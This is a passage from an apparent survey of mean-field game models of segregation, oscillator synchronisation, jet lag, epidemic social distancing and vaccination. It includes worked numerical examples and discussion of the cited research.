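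It would be hard to detect planning from opinions alone, for example from posts on social media. A population of planners in which 4 per cent of people are stubborn produces the same curve as a population of averagers in which 20 per cent are. To tell them apart, one would need to know independently how many people are stubborn, or to observe the response to an announcement that changes people's expectations before anybody's opinion has moved, since only planners would react to it.

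### Separate neighbourhoods

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed with a model of residential choice that a city can become completely segregated even if nobody wants it to. Households of two types live on a chessboard, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. If each household wants at least half its neighbours to be of its own type, the two types usually separate almost completely. In computer simulations, they also separate at lower thresholds.

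The mechanism is tipping. For example, a block might have four households of type A and six of type B, where the A households want at least 40 per cent of the block to be their own type, which is exactly their current share. If one of them leaves for a new job, the share falls to three in nine, or 33 per cent, and the other three now want to leave too. Wherever they go, they raise the share of type A, which makes that place more attractive to other A households.

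Achdou, Bardi and Cirant (2016), in *Mean Field Games models of segregation*, turned this into a game between two populations with densities m₁ and m₂. The state is a position in the city, and the control is the velocity at which a household moves. The running cost consists of an effort term and a term for the neighbourhood, which for population 1 is

the amount by which m₁/(m₁ + m₂) falls short of a threshold a₁,

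and zero if the share is above the threshold. A small constant in the denominator makes almost empty districts unattractive as well. Some versions add a cost for overcrowding, which Schelling's chessboard rules out because only one household fits on a square.

When thresholds are below one half and there is hardly any noise, a city with both groups evenly spread is an equilibrium, because each person's own group makes up half of their neighbours and there is no neighbourhood cost. A city with the groups in separate districts is also an equilibrium. The neighbourhood cost is zero for everyone in both cities, so preferences do not favour either. Separation persists because nobody gains by moving alone into the other district, where their own group's share would be close to zero.

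Achdou and colleagues computed long-run equilibria on a street of length 1 with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4. Their results depend on the noise, which represents moves people make for other reasons. The integral of m₁m₂ along the street can serve as a measure of mixing, and it equals 1 if both groups are evenly spread.

| Noise, σ²/2 | Integral of m₁m₂ |
| --- | --- |
| above about 0.1 | 1 (the groups mix completely) |
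| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000000007 |

These calculations started with the two groups in opposite halves of the street, so they show that mild preferences are enough to keep groups apart if random moves are rare, but not that a mixed street would separate. A two-dimensional simulation is better evidence for that. One group starts in the top half of a square city and the other in the right half, so they share the top right quarter, with equal densities. The first group has a threshold of 0.5 and the second 0.4, and the first also suffers twice as much from any shortfall. The first group leaves the shared quarter for the top left, while the more tolerant group stays and slowly spreads out.

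The less tolerant group also ends up with the smaller territory on the street. When both thresholds are 0.8 and people care about the composition of a whole neighbourhood instead of a single point, an empty strip opens between the groups. With thresholds of 0.3, the two territories touch. Separation is slightly weaker if people also consider the discomfort of their family and close neighbours.

### What a household expects of its neighbours

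Schelling's households react only to the present composition of their block, whereas households in the mean-field game also react to its expected future composition. Suppose an A household with a threshold of 0.4 lives in a block that is half A, and its yearly cost is any shortfall below that threshold. If it expects the other A households to stay, it expects no cost and stays too. If it expects them all to leave soon, it expects a cost of about 0.4 a year, or 4 over ten years, and leaves at once if moving costs less than that. Either expectation comes true if all the A households share it. Under Schelling's rule they would all stay in either case, because the share of A households is still above the threshold.

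Expectations may also keep the city from settling. In another simulation by Achdou and colleagues, both groups want a share of 70 per cent. At a low noise level of 0.045, they divide the street and stay put until shortly before the final time. At 0.12, they separate but keep swapping sides. Achdou and colleagues suspect that this game also has a calmer equilibrium that their method did not find. The swapping may therefore depend on which solution the program found.

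All the cities in these tests are invented. Testing the game on real cities would require separating the effect of preferences from the effects of prices, incomes and discrimination, which the cost function leaves out. Segregated districts alone are weak evidence for the game, because Schelling's simpler rule produces them too. Evidence that people move out because they expect the composition of their block to change, before it has changed, would favour the game over Schelling's rule.

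### Oscillators in step

Fireflies that flash together, heart cells that beat together and an audience that claps in time are all examples of synchronisation. The standard model of it, by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, describes N oscillators by their phases θ_k, which are positions on a circle:

dθ_k/dt = ω_k + (K/N) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_k).

Each oscillator has a natural speed ω_k, and the others pull it forward if they are ahead and back if they are behind. If the coupling K is weak, the phases stay scattered. Above a critical value of K, some of the oscillators synchronise.

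Huibing Yin, Prashant Mehta, Sean Meyn and Uday Shanbhag first turned this into a mean-field game, as *Optimal Control and Potential Games in the Mean Field* (2024) recounts. Carmona, Cormier and Soner (2022), in *Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game*, gave it the first rigorous treatment, for oscillators that all have the same natural speed. The state X is the phase and the control a is a change of speed, with dX = a dt + σ dW. Each oscillator minimises

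E ∫ e^(−βt) ( a²/2 + κ · average of [1 − cos(X − Y)] ) dt,

where the average runs over the phases Y of all the others and β is the discount rate. The term 1 − cos(X − Y) is 0 for two oscillators in step and 2 for two at opposite points of the circle.

An even spread around the circle is always an equilibrium, since then no phase is better than another and nobody has a reason to make an effort. Whether other equilibria exist depends on κ. To find the threshold value of κ, let r be the degree of order, the average of cos X when the population clusters around phase 0. It is 0 for an even spread and 1 if everyone is in step.

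1. If an oscillator expects a small order r, its running cost is, up to a constant, −κr cos x.
2. For small r one can drop the squared slope from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and its solution is u = −κr cos x / (β + σ²/2).
3. Oscillators that steer down the slope of u settle into a density proportional to exp(−2u/σ²). Its order is approximately κr/κ_c, with κ_c = βσ² + σ⁴/2.

If κ is below κ_c, the outcome is less ordered than the forecast and small clusters dissolve, but above κ_c order reinforces itself. Carmona and colleagues proved that ordered equilibria exist for every κ above κ_c and approach perfect synchrony as κ grows. In a numerical example with β = 1/2 and σ = 1, κ_c is 1. At κ = 0.8 an uneven population spreads out evenly, while at κ = 2 a population that starts in two clusters soon merges into one.

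They conjectured that there is only one ordered equilibrium for each κ, apart from rotations of the circle. Munoz (2026) proved this in *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game*. He showed that the graph of resulting order against expected order always bends downward. Since it starts at zero with slope κ/κ_c, the two are equal at no more than one nonzero value, and only if κ exceeds κ_c. His result also shows that order grows continuously from zero as κ passes the threshold. In the same year, Felix Höfer proved that below the threshold every equilibrium approaches the even spread, whatever the starting distribution.

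The stationary state is unique only up to rotation, because its equations do not determine the phase at which the population synchronises. In the simulations by Carmona and colleagues, the starting distribution determines this phase.

### What planning adds to synchrony

Munoz also shows that if β grows without limit while κ/β stays equal to a fixed K, the game turns into its short-sighted limit, the classical Kuramoto model with noise, whose threshold is K = σ². With σ = 1, the threshold κ_c falls from 10.5 at β = 10 to 1 at β = 1/2, and to 0.5 for agents who do not discount the future. Patient agents synchronise at a much weaker coupling because they weigh the effort of synchronising against a longer period of benefit. There is still one threshold, with one ordered state above it.

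Planning can change how a population reaches an ordered state. Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, studied a version with only two states. Above the threshold, and with discounting, the population can oscillate around an even split before it settles in an ordered state. If agents care about their long-run average cost, some equilibria cycle for ever. Agents who reacted only to the present split could not produce such oscillations. The share in state 1 describes the whole population, and if its rate of change depended only on its present value, it could not rise through 60 per cent at one time and fall through it at another. In the game it can, because agents at the same split may expect different futures.

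Real oscillators differ in their natural speeds, which makes it harder for them to synchronise. In *Kuramoto Mean Field Game with Intrinsic Frequencies*, Carmona, Cormier and Soner (2025) gave each agent a fixed speed drawn from a distribution. For β = 1 and σ = 2, the coupling threshold rises from 12 for identical oscillators to about 13.8 when the speeds follow a bell curve with variance 1. If the population consists of groups with opposite speeds, an even spread has been proved stable only up to a coupling that can lie below the threshold given by the formula.

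Flocking can be modelled in a similar way. The state of a bird is its position and velocity, the control is its acceleration, and the cost rises with the difference between its velocity and that of the others. If every bird gives all the others equal weight, the velocities behave like opinions in the opinion game without stubbornness, and any common velocity is an equilibrium. In the usual flocking models, such as that of Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale, each bird adjusts to its neighbours' present velocities, much as people adjust to others' opinions in the averaging models.

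### Jet lag

The suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain region, controls the body's daily rhythm. It contains about 10,000 cells that act as clocks, each with a natural period slightly longer than 24 hours. Carmona and Graves (2018), in *Jet Lag Recovery*, treat these cells as players. The state is a cell's phase and the control is how much it speeds up or slows down. The cost has terms for effort, being out of step with the other cells and being out of step with the sun. A journey across time zones shifts the phase of the sun.

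A cell minimises its long-run average cost, which a recovery of any finite length does not change, so the criterion gives cells no incentive to recover quickly. Carmona and Graves deal with this in two ways. In one version, the cells keep their strategy from the home time zone but apply it relative to the new sunrise. In the other, they play a new game over the recovery period.

Their numerical solutions suggest that recovery takes about as long after a flight east as after a flight west, but that the cells incur a higher cost after flying east. As a rough illustration, suppose that the cells' natural day is 24.5 hours, so that they fall half an hour behind the sun each day unless they speed up, and that they adapt to a six-hour shift in ten days. After a flight east they must gain 0.6 hours a day on top of the usual half hour, or 1.1 in all. After a flight west they must lose 0.6 hours a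 day, but 0.5 of that happens without effort, leaving 0.1. With an effort cost of a²/2, the total over the ten days is 121 times as high after the flight east.

Cells do not plan, and the cost function only summarises what they are adapted to do. The version in which they reuse a learned plan is therefore easier to accept, because they do not have to foresee how the other cells will recover from a particular flight.

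The game makes a prediction that could distinguish it from a model without planning. Zhixin Lu and colleagues had earlier modelled the same cells with Kuramoto's classical equations and found that recovery takes longer after a flight east. The common complaint that flying east is worse fits both models, because it does not separate how long recovery takes from how much strain it causes. Measuring how many days travellers' body clocks need to adjust in each direction would separate the two.

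## Social distancing as a game

In the opinion and synchronisation games, people gain by doing what others do. In an epidemic they usually gain by doing the opposite, because it is safer to go out when others are careful. Each person's risk depends on how many others are infected, and that number depends on how careful people have been and expect to be. A mean-field game can describe this feedback if the state is a person's health instead of a position.

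### The SIR model

The standard model of an epidemic goes back to William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927. It divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, with shares s, i and r that add up to 1. The recovered are immune, and this group usually includes the dead. If the unit of time is the average infectious period, the shares change as follows:

ds/dt = −k s i,  di/dt = k s i − i,  dr/dt = i.

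The contact rate k is the number of people one infected person would infect over the infectious period if everyone else were susceptible. When people behave normally, k equals the basic reproduction number R0.

Infections rise as long as ks is above 1. Once s falls below 1/R0, they decline even if nobody takes care, and the population has reached herd immunity. For R0 = 4 this happens when 75 per cent of people have been infected. However, many of them are still infectious at that moment and go on to infect others. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0 for an epidemic that starts with very few cases. With R0 = 4, the infected share peaks at 40 per cent, and the epidemic ends only when 98 per cent of people have been infected.

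This calculation assumes that people behave normally while 40 per cent of the population is ill.

### Health states instead of positions

A person cannot drift gradually from susceptible to infected. In a finite-state mean-field game, an agent jumps from state j to state l at a rate q_jl that may depend on its control a and on the population m. Roy, Singh and Narahari (2023), in *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics*, describe a person in this way, with jumps between susceptible, infected, vaccinated and recovered. The value function is then a short list of numbers U_j, one for each state, and the population distribution is a list of shares m_j:

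−dU_j/dt = min over a of [ c_j(a, m) + Σ_l q_jl(a, m)(U_l − U_j) ],

dm_j/dt = Σ_l ( m_l q_lj − m_j q_jl ),

where c_j is the running cost in state j. These are ordinary differential equations, but the shares are still known at the start and the values at the end.

For the SIR model, suppose that people know whether they have been infected, that infection has a one-off cost C, and that a susceptible person pays c(k) per unit of time to keep their contact rate at k. The forward equations are those of the epidemic. If the costs of other people's contacts play no role, the backward system reduces to a single equation for U, the cost that a susceptible person still expects:

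−dU/dt = min over k of [ k i (C − U) + c(k) ], with U = 0 at the end.

Bremaud and Ullmo (2022), in *A Social structure description of epidemics propagation*, derive an equation of this form. The term k i (C − U) is the incentive to be careful. The infection pressure k i is the rate at which a susceptible person catches the disease. The value lost on infection is C − U, which is less than C because a person who falls ill no longer has to fear or avoid infection.

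Suppose infection costs C = 1000 and 2 per cent of people are infected. If a susceptible person expects a further cost of 400 over the rest of the epidemic, each unit of contact rate adds 0.02 × (1000 − 400) = 12 to their expected cost per infectious period. If they expect a further cost of 900, perhaps because they think almost everyone will catch the disease, it adds only 2. A person who is fairly sure to be infected eventually therefore has little reason to avoid infection today, and the prospect of a vaccine makes people more careful because it lowers the cost they expect later.

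The equation also implies that people who know they are still susceptible distance most strictly after the epidemic's peak. The value U falls over time because less of the epidemic remains, so C − U rises. At the peak, i is momentarily constant but C − U is still rising, so the incentive to distance is still growing.

### Three models in which people know their own health

*Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic* (Reluga, 2010) is an early game of this kind. Susceptible people choose how much to distance each day, and each further increase lowers their risk of infection by less. The main parameter besides R0 is efficiency, roughly the largest number of infectious periods for which a person could isolate before isolation became worse for them than catching the disease. If efficiency is too low, nobody distances, however infectious the disease.

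In the example that Reluga plots, epidemics with and without distancing follow exactly the same course until the risk is high enough for people to respond. This is because even the first small investment in distancing has a cost proportional to its size. With a quadratic cost such as c(k) = (k − R0)², the first small reduction in contacts has almost no cost, so people respond however few infections there are.

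Reluga found that distancing benefits individuals most when R0 is about 2, and that without a vaccine it never recovers more than 30 per cent of the cost of infection. Distancing helps less at a low R0 because the epidemic is small, and at a high R0 because a person has to be very careful for a long time and is still likely to catch the disease.

In *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19* (2020), Elie, Hubert and Turinici proved that an equilibrium exists in a model very close to the equations above. People bear a cost for distancing until they are infected, and then a one-off cost. If each further reduction in contacts costs more than the last, each person has exactly one best plan for any given course of the epidemic. The proof does not establish whether the equilibrium is also unique. In their simulations, people cut their contacts quickly and return to normal more slowly.

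*Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* (Cho, 2020) lets infected and recovered people, as well as susceptible people, choose how many contacts to make. Everyone knows their own state and has a preferred number of contacts, which is lower for those who are ill. Infected and recovered people can't catch the disease, so they make the number of contacts they prefer. Only susceptible people make fewer. With Cho's main parameters, a healthy person prefers 5 contacts and an infected person 3, which corresponds to an R0 of 4.5.

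In the standard SIR model, the number of infected people rises faster if people recover more slowly, because each has more time to infect others. In Cho's simulations of the game, slower recovery makes the epidemic more gradual, because a longer illness is also worse to have and susceptible people cut their contacts further. A disease that hardly reduces people's activity spreads as if it were more infectious, because those who have it keep meeting others.

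### A solution by formula

All these equilibria were calculated numerically, but *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for one case. In its model, people know what share of the population is infected but not their own state, as with a disease that often causes no symptoms. Each person therefore bears the cost of distancing throughout the epidemic, even after recovery. An infection costs C, distancing costs (k − R0)² per infectious period, and the epidemic lasts until it dies out by itself.

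1. Let U now be only the infection cost that a susceptible person still expects, so that −dU/dt = k i (C − U). The value lost on infection, C − U, grows at the relative rate k i. The susceptible share s shrinks at the same relative rate, so s(C − U) stays constant.
2. At the end U = 0 and s has its final value s_f, so the constant is C s_f and the value lost is C − U = C s_f/s. The fraction s_f/s is the chance that someone who is susceptible now will escape infection altogether. Being infected today costs C only to people who would otherwise have escaped.
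3. A person does not know whether they are still susceptible, but the probability is s. An extra unit of contact rate therefore adds i × s × C s_f/s = C s_f i to their expected cost per unit of time, and s cancels out.
4. It also saves 2(R0 − k) in distancing costs. At the best contact rate the two are equal, which gives

k = R0 − (C s_f/2) i.

People thus reduce their contacts in proportion to the current number of infections, so they are most careful at the peak. As the epidemic goes on, each person is less likely to still be susceptible, but those who are have a better chance of never being infected, and the two effects cancel. Epidemiologists had already assumed similar rules, for example in models of HIV, without deriving them from people's interests.

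The final share s_f appears in the rule and also depends on it, but for high C it is close to 1/R0. The epidemic then peaks early, while s is still close to 1. Since ks = 1 at the peak, k is close to 1 there, and putting k = 1 and s_f = 1/R0 into the rule gives

peak infected share ≈ 2R0(R0 − 1)/C.

Near the end, s is close to 1/R0 and i is small, so the SIR equations become approximately

di/ds = (C/(2R0²)) i − R0 (s − 1/R0).

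For high C, i follows the straight-line solution of this equation, which reaches zero at s = 1/R0 − 2R0²/C. So the share of people infected beyond the herd immunity threshold is about 2R0²/C.

For R0 = 4 and C = 1000, the formulas give a peak of 2.4 per cent of people infected at once (the full solution gives about 2.65 per cent), compared with 40 per cent if nobody changes their behaviour. At the peak, people have cut their contacts to slightly more than a quarter of normal. In all, 78 per cent of people are infected instead of 98 per cent. The share who have ever been infected takes about 25 infectious periods to rise from 5 to 60 per cent, instead of little more than one. If the infectious period is ten days, that is about eight months instead of twelve days.

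An infection cost of C = 1000 is very high. For R0 = 4, complete isolation has a cost of R0² = 16 per infectious period, so catching the disease is as bad as spending 62 infectious periods in isolation. Schnyder and colleagues calculate that the peak starts to fall noticeably when C is above about 59, or 4 periods of isolation. The total number of cases falls substantially only when C is above about 139, or 9 periods. For a milder disease, the ordinary SIR model is a good approximation.

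### Is the rule an equilibrium?

Schnyder and colleagues present this solution as a Nash equilibrium for every infection cost. They checked that nobody can gain by changing their contact rate at a single moment. A lasting change of plan is a different matter, and it is easy to test. Let a person's exposure be the total of κi over the epidemic, where κ is their own contact rate. Their chance of escaping infection is e to the power of minus the exposure. If everybody else follows the rule and C = 1000, the expected costs of three plans are approximately:

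| Plan | Cost if R0 = 2 | Cost if R0 = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the rule | 583 | 957 |
| Ignore the epidemic | 638 | 956 |
| Cut contacts 30 per cent more than the rule | 588 | 943 |

The rule is the best of the three for R0 = 2 but the worst for R0 = 4. The example with the peak of 2.4 per cent therefore describes a population that follows the rule but is not in equilibrium, because everybody could do better by being more careful.

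The rule for R0 = 4 lowers a person's exposure from 3.13 to 1.52, which raises their chance of escaping infection from 4 to 22 per cent. The same further reduction in exposure helps someone who is already careful more, because it multiplies a larger chance of escaping. This growing benefit can outweigh the growing burden of distancing. The rule can be a best plan only if it lowers exposure by no more than 1. When the harm from infection is very large, this condition fails for R0 above about 3.1.

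People who know they are still susceptible can ignore past risks and choose the best contact rate for the rest of the epidemic. People who do not know their state must consider that they may already have had the disease, in which case further care is wasted. Having taken risks in the past therefore gives them a reason to take more.

In a follow-up, *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics*, Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) report another way for the solution to fail. They let transmission depend on the infected person's behaviour as well as the susceptible person's. The reduction in contacts is still proportional to the number of infections, but scaled down by a factor x, which measures how much of the effect of distancing the susceptible person controls. For R0 = 4 and x below two thirds, the solution stops being an equilibrium if the infection cost is high enough. Schnyder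 and colleagues do not know what replaces it.

### Identical people who behave differently

In all the equilibria considered so far, people with the same costs behave in the same way. Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos (2021), in *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, do not require this. Their players also do not know their own state. Each week they decide how much to go out, between a minimum needed to live and a maximum set by the government. Their enjoyment is proportional to how much they go out, and is greater when others are out too.

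In this model, a player's best plan is to go out either as little or as much as possible each week. A two-week example illustrates why. An active week adds 3.75 to the player's payoff and carries a 50 per cent risk of infection, which reduces the payoff by 10.

| Active weeks | Enjoyment | Chance of infection | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| one | 3.75 | 50% | −1.25 |
| two | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |

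A second week of going out adds only 25 percentage points to the risk of infection, because the person may already have been infected in the first. Always going out and never going out are equally good, and staying at home for only one week is worse than either. Some people can therefore go out all the time while others with the same preferences stay at home. If too many went out, the risk would rise and some would prefer to stay at home.

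Kordonis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that at equilibrium each player goes out in the weeks when the enjoyment is high enough compared with the infection pressure. The threshold for going out may differ between players. Of two players with the same parameters, one goes out in every week that the other does, and possibly in more. Over ten weeks there are 1,024 possible plans, but at most 11 of them occur at an equilibrium.

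People who are more vulnerable, less sociable or more likely to still be susceptible go out less. A small difference in any of these can move someone from one extreme to the other. In the model, differences in caution between similar people can arise without differences in character or belief, even though that may be what they look like in real life.

This result depends on the value of going out being linear. With a quadratic cost of distancing, moderate distancing carries only a small penalty, and for R0 = 2 everyone can follow the same moderate plan. The table compares the assumptions of the five models.

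| Model | Who pays for distancing | What people know about their own health | Do identical people behave alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluga | susceptible people | their current state | yes |
| Elie and colleagues | people who have not been infected | whether they have been infected | yes |
| Cho | in effect only susceptible people, since the others do not hold back | their current state | yes |
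| Schnyder and colleagues | everyone, throughout | only probabilities | by assumption |
| Kordonis and colleagues | everyone, throughout | only probabilities | not always |

The right assumption depends on the disease and on testing. If most infections cause clear symptoms, or if tests are cheap and reliable, people know roughly which state they are in. For an infection that often goes unnoticed, the last two rows are closer to the truth, at least until people can find out whether they are immune.

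### When going out is better in company

If others stay at home, going out becomes safer, but it may also become pointless. In *Nash SIR*, McAdams (2020) separates three kinds of activity: those people can do alone, those that require public spaces but no company, such as a walk, and those that require other people, such as office work or meeting friends. The benefit of the last kind is proportional to the share of the population available to meet.

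For a simplified example, suppose that an evening out costs 2 in time and money. It is worth 5 times the share of friends who also go out, and its expected infection cost is 2 times that share. The net benefit is then

3 × (share who go out) − 2.

A person gains 1 by going out if everyone else does and loses 2 by going out alone, so everyone going out and everyone staying home are both equilibria. People prefer to go out if they expect more than two thirds of the others to do so. If infections become more common and the infection cost rises from 2 to 4 times the share of people who go out, the net benefit of going out is negative for any share, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay home.

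In a full epidemic these choices affect later infections, so the same disease, costs and starting point may lead to several equilibrium epidemics. McAdams concludes that the harm an epidemic does can depend on what people believe others believe. A political leader's statement can then change the epidemic's course by coordinating expectations, without changing anybody's costs. Other interventions, such as better technology for remote work, change which epidemics are possible. McAdams provides an algorithm that computes all the equilibrium epidemics by solving the equations for different final conditions.

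People in this model know only whether they have been sick. Those who have been sick know that they are immune and go out freely. Those who have not cannot tell whether they are susceptible, infected without symptoms, or already immune. Cho assumes that people know more than this, and Schnyder and colleagues assume that they know less.

McAdams also warns against drawing lessons from models that leave out company effects. In such models, one person's caution always makes others less cautious. In reality, the main reason to stay at home can change during an epidemic. It is probably the lack of company when few people are infected and the risk of infection when many are.

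### Age groups and contact networks

The SIR model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A mean-field game can allow for differences between groups, as it does for crowds made up of several groups, by giving each group its own value function and its own shares of susceptible, infected and recovered people.

Bremaud and Ullmo divide the population into young people, adults and retired people, who meet in schools, workplaces, households and the wider community. The model assigns infection a cost 10 times as high for an adult as for a young person and 1,000 times as high for a retired person, and the cost rises for everyone when hospitals are full. In their simulations, retired people cut their contacts sharply, mainly in the community, where this is easiest. Young people hardly change their behaviour, and adults are in between. If the infection cost is five times higher,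 people are careful enough to keep infections below the level that fills hospitals.

Contacts also differ within an age group. *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* (Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo, 2025) places people on a network and assumes that those with the same number of contacts behave the same way. An infected person with four contacts caught the disease from one of them, so can infect at most three others. The share infected among people with the same number of contacts doesn't capture this limit, so the model also tracks how often a susceptible person is linked to an infected one.

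In each of the first simulations, everyone has the same number of contacts, and the infection rate per contact is set so that the two multiply to 4. Without any change in behaviour, an early case would still infect only 1.5 people on average in a network with 4 contacts each, 2 with 6 contacts, and 3.2 with 20.

In one version, the cost of distancing is proportional to a person's number of contacts. Halving contacts for one infectious period costs 4 for someone with 4 contacts and 20 for someone with 20, while infection costs 50. People then make the greatest effort when they have about 6 contacts. With fewer, the epidemic is too weak to justify as much effort, and with many more, distancing costs too much. If distancing costs everyone the same, effort instead increases with the number of contacts, because the epidemic is more intense.

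In these simulations people make their greatest effort slightly after the peak, as expected from the argument about C − U. Bremaud and colleagues call this "reverse anticipation". Early on, people see a long period of restraint ahead and prefer to risk infection. Once the end is in sight, a short effort may be enough to avoid infection altogether.

Another simulation uses a more realistic network, in which the number of contacts ranges from 2 to 100 and people with many contacts tend to know one another. The best-connected 7 per cent have 31 contacts on average and account for about a quarter of all contacts. They are infected before everyone else and can hardly avoid it, since distancing would only delay their infection. Once they are immune, the people still susceptible have fewer contacts on average, so the epidemic declines sooner. As a result, people with few contacts have fewer infections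 than they would in a network where everyone had as few contacts as they do. An individual's chance of escaping infection therefore depends a good deal on their position in the network, as well as on how careful they are.

On a very large network, a graphon can take the place of the groups. If W(r,q) is again the strength of the connection between labels r and q, the infection pressure on a person with label r is

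k(r) ∫ W(r,q) k(q) i(q) dq,

where k(q) and i(q) are the contact rate and the infected share among people with label q, and the baseline transmission rate is part of W. Like other graphon games, this works well only if people have many neighbours. For someone who meets the same four people every week, the pairwise model of Bremaud and colleagues is the better approximation.

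## Vaccination, and what a health authority would choose

People in the distancing game weigh their own risk against their own inconvenience but ignore the infections they might pass on, just as people on the beach ignore the crowding they cause for their neighbours. A planner who wanted the best average outcome would count these effects too. Mathematicians call the planner's problem mean-field control, and its solution the social optimum.

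### The planner's beach

On the beach with the tiresome walk, a person at x pays 4x + m(x), and at equilibrium everyone pays 2.83. A planner who places all the towels minimises the average cost instead,

∫ (4x + m) m dx.

One more person at x bears 4x + m(x) and also increases crowding for the m(x) people already there, which adds a total harm of m(x). The planner therefore counts 4x + 2m(x) for each spot. At the optimum this sum is the same at all occupied spots, because otherwise moving a few people would lower the total. Setting it equal to 4 gives m(x) = 2 − 2x, which has the required area of 1.

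| Spot x | Equilibrium density | Planner's density | Cost to a person there | Harm to others | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The average cost is now 2.67, so the price of anarchy is 2.83/2.67, or 1.06. People at the back have nearly twice the cost of those at the water, and they would move if they were free to. A toll equal to m(x) would keep them in place, because everyone's total cost, including the toll, would then be 4. If the planner refunded the tolls in equal shares of 1.33, everyone's cost would fall to 2.67, which is lower than at equilibrium.

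In a population that moves over time, the planner's backward equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with one more term:

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) D²u + H(x, Du) = f(x, m) + h(x, m).

Here h(x,m) is the amount by which one more person at x would raise everybody else's running costs. The final cost gains a similar term, and the Fokker-Planck equation stays the same. The function u now measures how much one more person at x would add to the whole population's costs. If people's dislike of density is proportional to it, with f = κm as in the model of the cylinder crossing a crowd, then h = κm as well, and the social optimum is the equilibrium of a crowd that dislikes density twice as much.

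### What one infection costs everybody else

In an epidemic, the extra term appears in the equation for an infected person. Let α be the cost of being ill for one infectious period, U_I the future cost of an infected person and U_S that of a susceptible one. For someone who counts only their own costs,

−dU_I/dt = α − U_I.

Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, derive the planner's version, which in this notation is

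−dU_I/dt = α − U_I + k s (U_I − U_S).

An infected person infects ks others per infectious period, and each of them moves from the cost U_S to the cost U_I. Suppose ks stays at 0.5, so the epidemic is in decline, and susceptible people are otherwise likely to escape infection, so U_S is close to zero. One infection then leads on average to 0.5 more, then 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two including the first. The planner therefore counts the cost of the first infection as 2α, while the person who risks it counts α. If nearly everybody will catch the disease anyway, U_S is close to U_I and the extra term is small.

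The planner may also place the burden of distancing on different people than the equilibrium does. Roy and colleagues compare the two solutions for an SIR model with R0 = 2, in which the cost of distancing is proportional to the reduction in contacts. The planner isolates infected people and leaves susceptible people unrestricted. At equilibrium, infected people do not distance, because it no longer benefits them, and susceptible people isolate near the peak. In the model of Elie and colleagues, the gap between equilibrium and optimum is widest just before and just after the peak.

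Schnyder and colleagues' planner reduces infections by concentrating distancing at the right time, not simply by increasing it. With R0 = 4, α = 400 and no vaccine until long after the epidemic, the epidemic under the optimal policy lasts hardly longer than an uncontrolled one, yet fewer people catch the disease than when people decide for themselves. Without a vaccine, herd immunity requires 75 per cent of people to be infected, so the planner can prevent only the infections beyond that.

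The comparison is weaker because people who decide for themselves follow the distancing rule from the last section, which is again probably not a true equilibrium at R0 = 4 and α = 400.

### Relying on other people's vaccination

Vaccination makes the gap easy to calculate. Suppose that people decide once, before an epidemic with R0 = 2, whether to take a vaccine that protects fully. It costs them 10 in money, time and side effects, and an infection costs 100. If a share p takes it, the chance π that an unvaccinated person catches the disease follows from the SIR model:

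1 − π = e^(−2(1 − p)π).

| Share vaccinated | Risk to an unvaccinated person | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 80 |
| 25% | 58% | 46 |
| 40% | 31% | 23 |
| 47.3% | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 0% | 5 |

At equilibrium, getting vaccinated and risking infection must be equally bad, so the risk is 10 per cent and 47.3 per cent of people are vaccinated. The planner chooses 50 per cent, at which the epidemic cannot start. The two shares differ by less than three percentage points, but the price of anarchy is 2. The planner's choice is not an equilibrium, because at 50 per cent an unvaccinated person runs no risk, so a vaccinated person could have avoided a loss of 10 by skipping the vaccine.

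In 2004, Chris Bauch and David Earn analysed a game of this kind in which each person chooses a probability of vaccinating. Mean-field games also let people choose when to get vaccinated. According to *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026), Laguzet and Turinici were the first to treat vaccination as a mean-field game. In their model, each person chooses whether and when to get vaccinated, and the best time depends on how many others have already done so. Laguzet and Turinici proved that an equilibrium exists and applied the model to the influenza A(H1N1) epidemic of 2009–2010 in France.

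In such a model, when people stop vaccinating depends on how bad they think the vaccine is compared with the remaining risk. If a campaign ends while the risk is still high, this suggests that people see serious drawbacks in the vaccine, provided they judge the risk correctly. Seasonal vaccines complicate the choice because their protection is partial and fades. *The spread of an epidemic* (2023) describes an influenza model with both features, in which an equilibrium still exists and the best time to vaccinate depends on both.

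### Vaccinate at full rate, then stop

Josu Doncel, Nicolas Gast and Bruno Gaujal let people choose a rate of vaccination instead of a date. Liu and Dayanıklı follow them and add distancing. Suppose that a susceptible person puts an effort ν between 0 and 1 into getting vaccinated. This costs c_v ν per unit of time and makes the person immune at the rate wν. With the contact costs from the last section, the value U of a susceptible person satisfies

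−dU/dt = min over k and ν of [ k i (C − U) + c(k) + ν (c_v − wU) ].

The last term is linear in ν, so its minimum is at ν = 0 or ν = 1. The best effort is 1 if wU is greater than c_v and 0 if it is smaller. The ratio c_v/w is the expected cost of becoming immune, and people vaccinate as long as the future cost they would avoid is higher than that. If the cost of effort were c_v ν²/2, the best effort would be wU/c_v whenever that is below 1, and it would taper off gradually. Liu and Dayanıklı consider the linear cost more realistic.

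People who stop do not start again. Liu and Dayanıklı prove this in their model as follows.

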